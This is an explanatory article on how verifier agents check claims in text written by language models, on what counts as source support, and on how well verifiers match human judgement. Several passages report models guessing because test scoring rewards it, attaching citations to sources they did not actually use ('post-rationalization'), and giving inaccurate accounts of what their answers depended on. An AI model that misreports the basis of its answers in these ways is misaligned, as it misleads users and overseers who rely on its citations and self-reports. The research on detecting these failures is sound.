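# Unsupported claims in text written by language models: how often verifier agents find them and what counts as support

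## How a verifier agent checks a draft

Large language models now write research reports, clinical summaries and whole scientific papers. Some of their statements go beyond the sources the model read, and some have no source anywhere. A human reader can catch these by checking the text against its sources, but the work is slow. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) note in *DeepFact* that a single claim can take hours to verify and that one report may contain hundreds. Developers and researchers therefore often give the job to a second model.

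A verifier agent is a language model, often with search or file tools, that judges whether sources support the claims in a draft. A claim is a checkable statement, either a whole sentence or part of one. The source set is the documents or files the verifier checks claims against. A claim counts as supported when a source, read in context, states or implies it.

### Why models state things without a source

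A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This makes it good at producing likely text, which is often but not always true. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model can learn from its training text what a birthday looks like, but no pattern links a person to a date. Kalai and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that after this first stage of training a model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even when the training text contains no errors.

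Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores a tenth of a point more on average than admitting ignorance. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later version of this argument, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on it than GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini got over three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer, made far fewer errors. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

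This work is about false claims. A verifier looks for unsupported claims, a slightly different category that includes correct guesses that have no source.

### From Wikipedia look-ups to agents that open files

Checking text claim by claim largely goes back to *FActScore* (2023), in which Min, Krishna and colleagues asked models for biographies, split each one into "atomic facts" and measured the share that Wikipedia supported. They thought sentences were too coarse a unit because a ChatGPT sentence at the time contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. ChatGPT scored 58%, though that figure is now out of date. In 2024, Wei and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with live web search in a method called SAFE, which *HalluLens* (2025) describes as splitting a response into individual facts and checking them through a search engine. *VERISCORE*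 (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) kept the search but extracted only claims that evidence could plausibly prove true or false. It uses each claim as a Google query and gives a model the titles and short excerpts of up to ten results.

Newer verifiers read more than excerpts. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts VeriScore to give the judging model the text of the pages a report cites. The agent built by Huang and colleagues reads the whole report for context, retrieves and summarises documents, and then puts follow-up questions to each document for details the summary left out. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to do the whole verification. The model groups related claims and reuses what it has found, so it needs about three searches per response, whereas SAFE needs more than a hundred. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru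 and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond web pages with SAURON, a verifier that inspects an AI assistant's action log and the files the assistant leaves behind.

### One sentence, step by step

In this invented example, a draft cites a city transport department's 2023 review for the following sentence: "The bike-share scheme, which opened in 2019 and is the envy of neighbouring cities, cut car traffic in the centre by 12%." According to the review, the scheme opened in May 2019, and car traffic in the centre fell by 12% between 2019 and 2022. The review also mentions that the city doubled parking charges in the same period.

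The verifier first splits the sentence into three claims: the scheme opened in 2019, it is the envy of neighbouring cities, and it cut car traffic in the centre by 12%. Each claim has to make sense alone, so the verifier must put the city's name back in. Splitting can lose important context. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a verifier that finds Smith opposing regulation of AI or health care may judge it false. Splitting can also go too far. Song and colleagues show SAFE turning praise of a museum into four overlapping claims, the first of which is "Longwood House is a place". Such trivial claims pass easily and make a draft look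 better than it is. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping sentences whole and flagging the entire sentence if any part fails, but this can raise the share of claims flagged. If only the traffic claim fails, their rule flags one claim out of one, while a verifier that splits the sentence and drops the opinion flags one out of two.

Next, the verifier selects which claims to check and drops the opinion "the envy of neighbouring cities". The instructions in *ReportBench* (2025) for finding uncited claims exclude opinions, vague statements and common knowledge. People disagree about which sentences contain factual claims. When three annotators sorted sentences this way for Metropolitansky and Larson, their agreement score was 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 in the final one. On this scale, 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. If the verifier drops a checkable claim at this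 step, it cannot flag that claim later.

Some verifiers also drop every claim without a citation, which raises the share of claims counted as supported. Chen and colleagues calculate the share both ways. For reports by OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research on one set of questions, the cited pages supported 64% of the cited claims but only 29% of all claims, because uncited claims counted as unsupported.

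Next the verifier needs a source. For the bike-share sentence, it opens the review. When a claim has no citation, *DEER* (2025) carries one forward from an earlier sentence, while the agent in *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches the web. The search may return the wrong document. Metropolitansky and Larson give the hypothetical example of a claim that Stephen Miller was the "architect" of an immigration policy, which is wrongly matched to a supporting page about a John Miller who designs buildings. The page may also fail to load. *CompareDR* (2026) instructs its checker not to treat a failed download as a contradiction. SAURON rejects a claim whose source it cannot retrieve and returns it with the reason so that the investigating model can revise it. A source that loads and supports the claim may still be a poor choice. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues,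 2026) therefore checks separately whether a claim has a citation, whether the cited source supports it, and whether that source is the correct one when several conflict. If the transport department had since published a corrected traffic count, the 12% figure would pass the check for support but fail the check for the correct source.

The verifier then compares the claim with the review. The opening date and the 12% figure match, but the verb does not, because the review records a fall and doesn't attribute it to the scheme. Ordinary software can compare numbers and dates, but checking a causal verb takes judgement. Sanayei and colleagues divide the work accordingly in SAURON, which compares exact values mechanically and sends interpretive claims to a separate model call. That call sees only the claim and the cited passage, so earlier reasoning cannot influence it.

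A verifier that is given too little of the source will flag good claims. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models answer clinical questions and back each claim with word-for-word quotes from medical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 attached genuine quotes to 98% of its claims, but a judging model given only those quotes found full support for 37%. The share rose to 85% when the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, so most of the shortfall came from the choice of quotes, not from the claims. A verifier can also make the opposite error and accept a passage because it concerns the right topic. Huang and colleagues found this error in general-purpose research agents that they used as verifiers.

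Finally, the verifier assigns a label and reports it. Wang and colleagues use Right, Wrong and Unknown, while Zhang and colleagues distinguish full support, partial support, no support and contradiction. The traffic claim would count as partial support under the second scheme, but studies differ on whether partial support is enough. A useful flag includes the claim, the passage and the reason for the label, which in this case is that the review reports the fall without attributing it to bike-share. With only the label "unsupported", the writer can't tell whether the claim overstates the source or the page failed to load.

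### Five failures under one name

Writers on AI often use "hallucination" for all of these errors, but the word covers at least five kinds of failure that need different repairs. The examples all use the same invented review as their only source.

| Failure | What is wrong | Example in a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | The content is made up and has no origin in any source | "Riders made 4.1 million trips in 2022", when nobody counted trips |
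| Misattributed | The content exists but belongs to another source, experiment or quantity | "Bus traffic in the centre fell by 12%", when the figure is for cars |
| Unsupported | The source set does not establish the claim, which may still be true | "The bikes come from a factory in Portugal", when the review does not mention the maker |
| Contradicted | A source on the same matter gives something else | "The scheme opened in 2017" |
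| Overstated | The sources support a weaker or narrower claim | "The scheme cut car traffic by 12%" |

The categories overlap because fabrication and misattribution are defined by where a claim came from, and the other failures by how it relates to the source set. A verifier that has only the review cannot tell the invented trip count from the possibly true remark about Portugal, because neither appears in the review.

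In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numerical claims by hand in 18 papers written by AI research agents, using the agents' own files as the source. Roughly four in five of the unsupported numbers did appear in those files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A simple test of whether a number appears anywhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers, so it would have missed most of the unsupported ones.

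An unsupported claim is not necessarily false. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a strict checker that certifies a number only when the surrounding text identifies the right source. Among the claims it failed to certify, annotators could trace 57% in one sample and 72% in another. In some material, few claims are contradicted. Annotators for Song and colleagues compared 320 claims with Google results and found 55% supported and 2.8% contradicted. For nearly all the rest, the results were inconclusive.

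### Four measures on 100 claims

To test a verifier, researchers compare its flags with human labels, judgements of support that people have made. Take 100 claims with invented numbers:

| Human label | Verifier flags | Verifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Supported | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

The flag rate is the share of checked claims that the verifier marks as unsupported, here 23 of 100, or 23%. The catch rate is the share of unsupported claims that it flags, 15 of 20, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags, 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are in fact unsupported, 15 of 23, or about 65%.

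The true rate of unsupported claims is 20%, close to the flag rate of 23%, but only because the eight false alarms happen to offset the five misses. In general:

flag rate = catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

If a verifier catches 75% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones, then in a draft with 4 unsupported claims out of 100, it will on average catch 3 and wrongly flag 9.6 others. The flag rate is then 12.6%, about three times the true rate, and fewer than one flag in four is correct. In a draft with 60 unsupported claims out of 100, it flags 49 on average, which is too few. Anyone who knows the catch and false-alarm rates can calculate the true rate from the flag rate. For example, if the verifier flags 23% of claims, the true rate is (23% − 10%) / (75% − 10%) = 20%. The accuracy of this correction depends on having measured both rates accurately,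 on similar text and with the same definition of support.

Published papers use different measures. Min and colleagues use "factual precision" for the share of facts that the source supports, which is 100% minus the flag rate when a verifier does the checking. Alfaqeeh and colleagues use "precision" for the share of certified claims that people could trace, which was 78 of 85. Zheng and colleagues report a "false support rate", the share of unsupported claims that a verifier passes, which is 100% minus the catch rate. On one of their test sets, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model without special training for the task, had a false support rate of 89%, or a catch rate of about 11%. At that rate, a verifier would find about two of the 20 unsupported claims in the table.

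## What counts as support for a claim

Two verifiers can both read a claim and its source correctly and still disagree about whether the source supports the claim, because one accepts an inference that the other rejects. Readers therefore can't learn much from the share of claims flagged as unsupported unless they know what the verifier counted as support.

### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets out a definition, "attributable to identified sources", that later work has built on. A system must supply each statement with specific passages, such as a paragraph of Wikipedia. The statement counts as attributable if a typical listener would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree that "According to these passages, [statement]".

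The listener judges the full meaning of the statement in its context. In one example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out. The system answers, "he was 25 years old". On its own, this sentence could be about anyone, so the claim to test is that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source gives his birth date, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968. The answer counts as supported because his age follows from these dates, even though the source doesn't state it.

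Rashkin and colleagues turned the definition into a two-step task. Annotators first read the output without the source and decided whether they could understand it. They then saw the source and decided whether it supported the output. Hiding the source at first made them stricter, because readers who can see it tend to fill in what the output leaves out. An output failed if any part lacked support, or if it dropped important context or changed even a slight detail.

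The first step raises the reported share of attributable answers by excluding those annotators can't understand. On 200 conversational questions, annotators could understand 43% of the answers from a small version of T5, an early Google language model, and they found 83% of those attributable. Counting the excluded answers as failures would have lowered the share to about 36%.

A statement can pass the test and still be false. If the source gave the wrong year for the album, an answer based on that year would pass, and the correct age would fail. Rashkin and colleagues leave truth to separate checks on the quality of the source. This lets a verifier judge support by reading the passages, even when the evidence needed to establish truth is unavailable.

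A matching passage is not always enough, either. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) draws on the philosophy of argument for the idea that evidence must justify a claim, not merely accompany it. It also describes half-truths, where a passage read alone supports the claim but something elsewhere defeats it. If the bike-share review gave the 12% fall on one page and withdrew the figure on another, the first page would still match the claim, so a verifier would have to read enough of the review to find the withdrawal.

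### Sentences or smaller claims

Rashkin and colleagues judged each output as a whole. This works for a one-sentence answer, but a long report would almost always fail. Most verifiers therefore judge smaller units, and their results depend on which unit they use.

There is no natural point at which to stop splitting a sentence into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which divides into one claim per state, and each of those can be divided further, eventually into "California exists". They compared four splitting methods, all using GPT-4o, on long answers by Microsoft's Copilot: VeriScore and SAFE, which were described earlier; DnD, which splits a sentence and adds missing context in one step; and their own method, Claimify.

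| Method | Claims produced | Share that follow from the original text |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% |

The flag rate depends on how many claims a method finds, because that number is the denominator. Suppose a document contains ten unsupported statements and every method keeps each one as a single claim. A method that finds 74 claims gives a flag rate of 13.5%, and one that finds 277 gives 3.6%. The last column of the table shows that splitting can also introduce errors. About 3,000 of DnD's claims did not follow from the text it was splitting, so a verifier that flagged them would count the splitter's mistakes as the writer's.

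Claimify is designed to avoid both trivial and distorted claims by working in stages. It first checks whether a sentence contains anything verifiable and rewrites it to keep only that part. Next it looks for ambiguity. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things, or that each did one. If the surrounding text would lead most readers to the same interpretation, Claimify writes that interpretation out. Otherwise it drops the sentence. It dropped at most 5.4% of sentences for this reason with any of the three models tested. Finally, it splits what remains into separate claims and adds inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The first stage matters most. Claimify scored 84 out of 100 for covering verifiable content and leaving out the rest, but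 only 54 without that stage.

Context lost when text is split into claims is harder to fix. Metropolitansky and Larson argue that missing context matters only if including it would change the verdict. To test this, they wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. With Google as the search engine, missing context changed the verdict for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and for 12% to 13% of the claims from the other three methods.

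Later work still lets the model refuse to split. The instructions in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) let it stop at "No verifiable claim" or "Cannot be decontextualized". *The Warrant Gap* instead uses the small pieces only to find evidence, then scores that evidence against the full original claim, so the splitter never has to restore lost context.

### Which sentences need a source

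Three annotators for Metropolitansky and Larson labelled 6,490 sentences from the Copilot answers and found a factual claim in 63% of them. The rest included advice, questions and opinions. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a verifier that treats everything as checkable will count examples and hypothetical cases as claims and may penalise a model unfairly for them.

*Citation Needed* (Redi, Morgan and colleagues, 2019) examines how Wikipedia editors decide which claims need a citation. It lists reasons for and against a citation, based on the rules of the English, French and Italian editions and on 36 editors' explanations of their decisions. Editors want a citation for quotations, statistics, surprising or controversial claims, a person's opinions, details of private life, scientific claims and historical facts that are not common knowledge. They do not ask for one when a statement is common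 knowledge, describes the plot of the book or film that the article is about, or is cited elsewhere in the article. When editors of the English edition applied the list to sentences from its best articles, they judged that 255 needed a citation and 80 did not. Historical facts, direct quotations and scientific facts made up about 80% of the 255.

A claim can have support without a citation beside it. Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires all content to be verifiable, but it requires inline citations only for quotations and for material that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. An article's opening summary may have no citations because the body has them. A verifier that looks only for a citation beside each sentence would flag that summary, while one that searches all the sources would pass it.

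Opinions also fall into two kinds. Wikipedia's editors want a source for a named person's opinion, because whether the person holds it is a matter of fact, but the writer's own opinion has no such source. *TriQua* (2026) checks attributed opinions by confirming that the opinion exists, so it treats "Critics described the movie as thrilling" as a claim about what critics expressed. It has a separate rule for facts mixed with opinion, such as "The innovative Company X released Product Y", where a source can establish that the company released the product but not that the company is innovative.

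It can be hard to tell when a claim is the writer's own reasoning. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence in which John stresses how much executives have supported him, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". This could mean that John spoke about mentorship, in which case the claim needs a source, or that the writer drew that lesson from his remarks.

Citations do not always appear where a reader needs them. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) includes an answer to a question about how long a character in a novel was in a coma. The answer attaches five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice", the book's title, which already appears in the question, but none to "three months", the fact the user wanted. A score averaged over the citations could be excellent without covering that fact.

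How uncited claims are treated can change which system looks better. On one set of questions, Chen and colleagues found that cited pages supported 72.5% of the cited claims in reports by LangChain's Open Deep Research and 71.7% in reports by Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. As a share of all claims, cited or not, the figures were 39.7% for LangChain's system and 56.4% for Perplexity's.

### Calculation, inference and synthesis

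A source rarely uses the draft's own words, so every rule has to allow some difference between the two. Rashkin and colleagues let a statement rest on several passages and allow arithmetic. In one of their examples, the source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the listener must also know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times refer to the cinema versions. People who know different things may therefore disagree about whether the source supports the claim.

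Wikipedia's no original research policy allows simple calculations but forbids combining published material to reach or imply a conclusion that the sources do not clearly state. Eswaran and colleagues gave their verifier much more lenient instructions. They told it to count a claim as correctly cited if it follows from the source by calculation, unit conversion or rounding, and to accept "~$1B" where the source has $950 million. They also told it to accept "reasonable interpretations/summaries" and synthesis from several cited sources.

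Suppose one study finds that a drug lowers blood pressure, and another finds fewer strokes among people with lower blood pressure. A draft then concludes that the drug prevents strokes. Wikipedia's rule forbids this conclusion, but the lenient instructions might allow it as synthesis. A careful listener would probably reject "According to these two studies, the drug prevents strokes", because neither study tracked strokes in people taking the drug.

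The strict rule flags every conclusion drawn by combining sources, because two accurate sources can yield a false conclusion and a reader who checks both citations will find nothing wrong with either. But people ask for research reports because they want someone to put the sources together, so a verifier that applies this rule will flag many of the most useful sentences. One solution is for the writer to mark the conclusion as an inference. The verifier can then check that the sources support each premise and judge separately whether the conclusion follows. Marking inferences also separates overstatement from ordinary summary.

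### Claims of absence, quotations and poor sources

A claim such as "no study has tested this drug in children" is hard to support under any rule that requires a passage, because a typical source has no passage corresponding to it. The simplest support is a source that makes the same claim, such as a systematic review whose authors searched for trials in children and found none. Rashkin and colleagues tie every statement to a time, so a review from 2021 supports a claim about what existed in 2021 but does not rule out a trial published since.

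Without such a review, the verifier has to do its own search, and finding nothing is weak evidence that nothing exists. A writer can make the claim checkable by narrowing it. For example, a search log can support "A PubMed search in March 2026 found no trials in children", and a verifier can check "None of the five reports mentions children" by reading all five. If the rule requires a passage that states the claim, a verifier would still flag the sentence about the five reports, although it is easy to confirm.

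Software can test whether a quotation appears word for word in its source. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) writes this test as a function that returns 1 if the text appears and 0 if it does not. A result of 1 does not establish who said the words, whether the next sentence took them back, or whether they support the writer's claim. In the clinical answers described earlier, nearly all the quotes were genuine, but far fewer fully supported their claims.

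A source can also support a claim but be a poor reason to believe it. Wikipedia asks for reliable, published sources, while the "according to" test has no such condition. Worledge and colleagues use a second score to rank some supporting sources above others. This is useful when sources conflict. In one answer that Eswaran and colleagues examined, a model gave a cryptocurrency token's record price as $0.195 without mentioning that another of its sources had $0.1812. A check for support alone would pass either price. Depending on the model, 6% to 10% of responses failed to resolve or mention such conflicts.

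### Whether the model must have used the source it cites

Some researchers think that a citation should name the text a claim came from, as well as a source that supports it. Worledge and colleagues call a source that supports an output "corroborative" and one that shaped it "contributive". They mainly had training data in mind as the contributive source, but the distinction also applies to documents that a model retrieves and reads before answering.

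Wallat and colleagues distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if, in addition, the document was among those the model retrieved and had a causal effect on the statement. Suppose a model writes from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then searches for a document that agrees and cites it. The citation is correct but unfaithful, which Wallat and colleagues call "post-rationalization". The finished answer looks the same whether or not this happened, so a verifier that has only the answer and the documents cannot detect it.

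The researchers looked for this in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model first answered questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a few words from each answer, usually two to four, added them to a passage the model had not cited for that statement, and ran the question again. The model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when it was a retrieved passage the model had not cited at all, 55% when the model had cited it for something else, and 12% when it was a random passage.

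These rates have no baseline for comparison, and the model might have cited some of the passages anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and compared each run with one in which they planted nothing. For passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in the answer, the raw rate was 79% to 90%. But the model cited those passages every time without the planted words, because the researchers had selected passages it already cited. Such a raw rate does not measure post-rationalization, which casts doubt on the 55% figure. For retrieved but uncited passages, the baseline was zero, and planting four words moved the citation in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and in 3% on a set based on other web pages.

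Khan and Bhuyan also note that, once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it may only be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this explains the result. Their example suggests a third possibility, that the new citation is incorrect. The model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of an unrelated Batman episode, the model cited the episode. That passage does not support the claim, so a verifier that reads it could catch the error. The experiment is good evidence that models sometimes choose citations by matching words, but weaker evidence about how often they answer from memory and then add a correct citation.

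A more direct test is to remove the information and see whether the answer changes. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave models questions and a user's suggested answer. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave that answer with the suggestion present but no more than once in four tries without it. They told the models to end each response by naming whatever information the answer depended on. Nine of eleven frontier models named the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had been influential. GPT-5.5 named it in 55% of those cases, but also in 23% of the cases where it had made no difference. Models' own reports of what their answers depended on are evidently unreliable, though training can improve them. Four small open models that Zhou and colleagues trained on the results of such removal tests were better than any of the eleven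 at distinguishing suggestions that had been influential from those that had made no difference.

Whether it matters that a writer actually used the cited source depends on the reader's purpose. Someone checking whether a claim holds up needs a source that supports it, and it matters little whether the writer found that source before or after writing the sentence, since people often look up references for things they already know. But if a user suggests an answer and the model agrees, the agreement is useful evidence only if the model would have given that answer without the suggestion. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who may need to know both that a legal document complies with local law and which earlier documents it borrowed from. Wallat and colleagues worry most about law and medicine, where sources are hard to read and a citation that looks correct may lead readers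 to trust an answer more than the process that produced it justifies.

Verifiers' flag rates measure only correctness, but this can be unclear because papers use different terms. Chen and colleagues use "citation faithfulness" for the share of cited claims that the cited pages support, which Wallat and colleagues would call correctness.

### What the labels separate

The simplest scheme labels each claim supported or not supported. Chen and colleagues use three labels: supported, contradicted and insufficiently evidenced. With three labels, a writer can tell whether to correct a claim or look for a better source. An experiment on investment memos uses five.

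Eswaran and colleagues instead classify a claim as "exact" if the retrieved material contains it, "derived" if it follows from that material by calculation or reasonable interpretation, and "fabricated" if the verifier can neither find nor derive it. This use of "fabricated" is broader than the ordinary one because it includes true statements that the model remembered from training, which most other schemes would call unsupported. The verifier, DeepSeek V3.1, produced the first three columns below. The last column adds the derived and fabricated shares to give the flag rate if only exact claims are accepted.

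| Model | Exact | Derived | Fabricated | Flag rate if only exact claims pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 70.2% | 28.6% | 1.2% | 29.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.0% | 31.4% | 1.5% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.4% | 32.0% | 1.6% | 33.6% |
| Qwen 235B | 74.6% | 23.4% | 1.8% | 25.1% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 61.7% | 32.9% | 5.5% | 38.4% |

Counting derived claims as unsupported raises GPT-5.2's rate from under 2% to about a third. GLM 4.7 has the lowest rate if derived claims count as supported, and Qwen 235B has the lowest if they don't. Neither rule is plainly right, because the derived group includes both safe conversions and interpretations that another reader might dispute. Counting calculations and interpretations separately would be more informative.

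The same researchers report "citation preciseness" of 87% to 97% for these models. This is the share of claims that have a citation, whether or not the cited source supports them.

### One passage under three rules

Take two invented reports as the source set. According to the first, Northfield's library began opening on Sundays in January 2022 and had 40,000 visits in 2021 and 50,000 in 2022. According to the second, Eastbrook's library began opening on Sundays in January 2023, and its visits rose by 10% that year. Neither report explains the rise or mentions borrowing. A draft based on them has five sentences:

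| Sentence in the draft | A source must contain the claim | "According to" test | Exact or derived claims pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northfield's library began opening on Sundays in January 2022. | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Its visits rose by 25% that year. | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| Eastbrook's library began opening on Sundays in January 2023, and its visits rose by 10% that year. | Pass | Pass | Pass |
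| Sunday opening helps town libraries attract more visitors. | Flag | Flag | Pass |
| No study has examined whether the extra visitors borrow books. | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| **Unsupported share** | **60%** | **40%** | **20%** |

The second sentence needs a calculation, since a rise from 40,000 to 50,000 is 25%. The fourth is a synthesis of the two reports. Both record a rise after Sunday opening began, but neither attributes the rise to Sunday opening, so a listener would not agree that, according to the reports, Sunday opening attracts visitors. A verifier told to accept reasonable interpretations might pass the sentence, as the table assumes, but a stricter model with the same instructions might not. The fifth sentence fails every rule because two library reports cannot show what researchers everywhere have studied.

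The unsupported share also depends on the unit the verifier checks. If the verifier uses the "according to" test but splits the third sentence into its two claims, it flags two claims out of six, or 33%. If it also extracts "Northfield has a library" and "Eastbrook has a library", the rate falls to 25%. If the first four sentences have citations and the fifth has none, a verifier that checks whole sentences but skips uncited ones flags one in four under the "according to" test, and none if derived claims pass. The unsupported share of the same five sentences can therefore range from 0% to 60%.

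With small changes, the draft would fully pass the "according to" test. The fourth sentence could become "Visits rose at both libraries in the year they began opening on Sundays", and the fifth could become "Neither report mentions borrowing".

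## Tests of verifiers against human judgement

One verifier may flag several times as many claims as another, even when both check the same claims against the same sources. Researchers need an outside standard to tell which is more accurate, and they usually use human labels.

### Five verifiers on the same answers

In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models answer questions that draw on several scientific papers. The models worked inside two published literature systems, OpenScholar and PaperQA2, and in a bare set-up without retrieval. The researchers fixed the passages each system supplied, so the test measures how the models cite, not how well the systems search.

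Five verifiers then judged whether each cited passage supported its sentence. AttrScore-3B is a small model trained for this task, and DeBERTa-NLI is a small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. The others were GPT-4o, an evaluation tool called RAGAS, and a checker from OpenScholar. AttrScore classified about 3% as unsupported, and DeBERTa classified 14% to 18% as unsupported.

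The researchers compared the verifiers with human judgement on 208 claim-passage pairs from SciFact, a set of scientific claims with human labels. The passage supported the claim in 137 pairs and contradicted it in 71. Recall is the share of supported claims that a verifier passes, so the false-alarm rate is 1 minus recall. Specificity is the catch rate, the share of contradicted claims that a verifier flags.

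| Verifier | Recall on supported claims | Specificity (catch rate) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| OpenScholar's checker | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| RAGAS | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.75 |

AttrScore misses nearly half of the contradicted claims, and DeBERTa rejects three quarters of the supported ones. Much of this difference comes from how strict the verifiers are. AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa can each give a score instead of a yes or no. Each scores a randomly chosen supported claim higher than a randomly chosen contradicted one 87% to 90% of the time. When the researchers adjusted the thresholds so that all three caught the same share of contradicted claims, they also wrongly rejected similar shares of supported claims. The wording of the prompt also changes strictness. On 802 further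 SciFact pairs, AttrScore caught 48% of unsupported claims with one prompt and 72% with another, while the share of supported claims it wrongly rejected rose from 6% to 13%.

Goo and colleagues also compared which sentences these three verifiers flagged in a sample of 300 from the literature systems. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, pairs of verifiers scored 0.90 to 0.96 on which sentences were supported but only 0.27 to 0.30 on which to flag. The published percentages correspond to 13 flags by AttrScore, 20 by GPT-4o and 53 by DeBERTa. AttrScore and GPT-4o both flagged five of the same sentences. The score for flags is twice the number of shared flags divided by the pair's total flags, which gives 10/33, or 0.30, for these two.

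The high scores on supported sentences are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because every verifier passed most sentences. If AttrScore and GPT-4o had flagged 13 and 20 sentences at random, they would still have scored about 0.94. The low score for AttrScore and DeBERTa on unsupported sentences is partly due to how many sentences each flagged. AttrScore flagged 13 and DeBERTa 53, so their score could not have exceeded 0.39, even though DeBERTa flagged nine of AttrScore's 13. AttrScore and GPT-4o provide better evidence of real disagreement, since they flagged similar numbers of sentences but mostly different ones. With so few flags, though, the 95% confidence interval for their score is wide, from 0.08 to 0.50.

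### From the flag rate to the true rate

In the earlier example of 100 claims, a verifier's flag rate and error rates were enough to recover the true share of unsupported claims. With *f* for the flag rate, *u* for the true rate, *d* for the catch rate and *a* for the false-alarm rate, the general relation is:

f = du + a(1 − u) = a + u(d − a)

Solving for *u* gives the correction:

u = (f − a) / (d − a)

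*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for model judges and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. If a verifier flags unsupported claims at a higher rate than supported ones, the formula gives a result between 0 and 1 only when *f* lies between *a* and *d*. A verifier with a false-alarm rate of 10% should flag about 10% of the claims in a text even when all of them are supported.

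AttrScore flagged far less than that. Goo and colleagues do not apply the correction, but their figures are enough to try it. With *a* = 0.10 and *d* = 0.54 from SciFact, and *f* of about 0.03 on the models' answers:

u = (0.03 − 0.10) / (0.54 − 0.10) = −0.16

An estimate of −16% unsupported claims is impossible, and the rates from the larger SciFact sample also give a negative estimate, about −7%. DeBERTa's result is further off. If it wrongly flags 75% of supported claims, it should have flagged at least 200 of the 300 sentences, but it flagged 53.

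The error rates measured on SciFact therefore do not apply to the audited answers. Goo and colleagues plausibly attribute much of DeBERTa's higher figure to false alarms, but its false alarm rate on these answers must have been far lower than on SciFact. One likely reason is that a model writing from a passage tends to reuse its wording, which makes support easier to recognise than in SciFact. The catch rate may also differ, because the unsupported SciFact claims in this test are all contradictions, whereas a citation can also fail when the passage does not address the claim.

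*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls the missing condition "judge invariance", which means that the judge makes errors at the same rates whichever model produced the text. It also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the catch rate is close to the false-alarm rate. An error of one percentage point in the flag rate moves the estimate by 2.3 points with AttrScore's SciFact rates and by 4.5 points with DeBERTa's.

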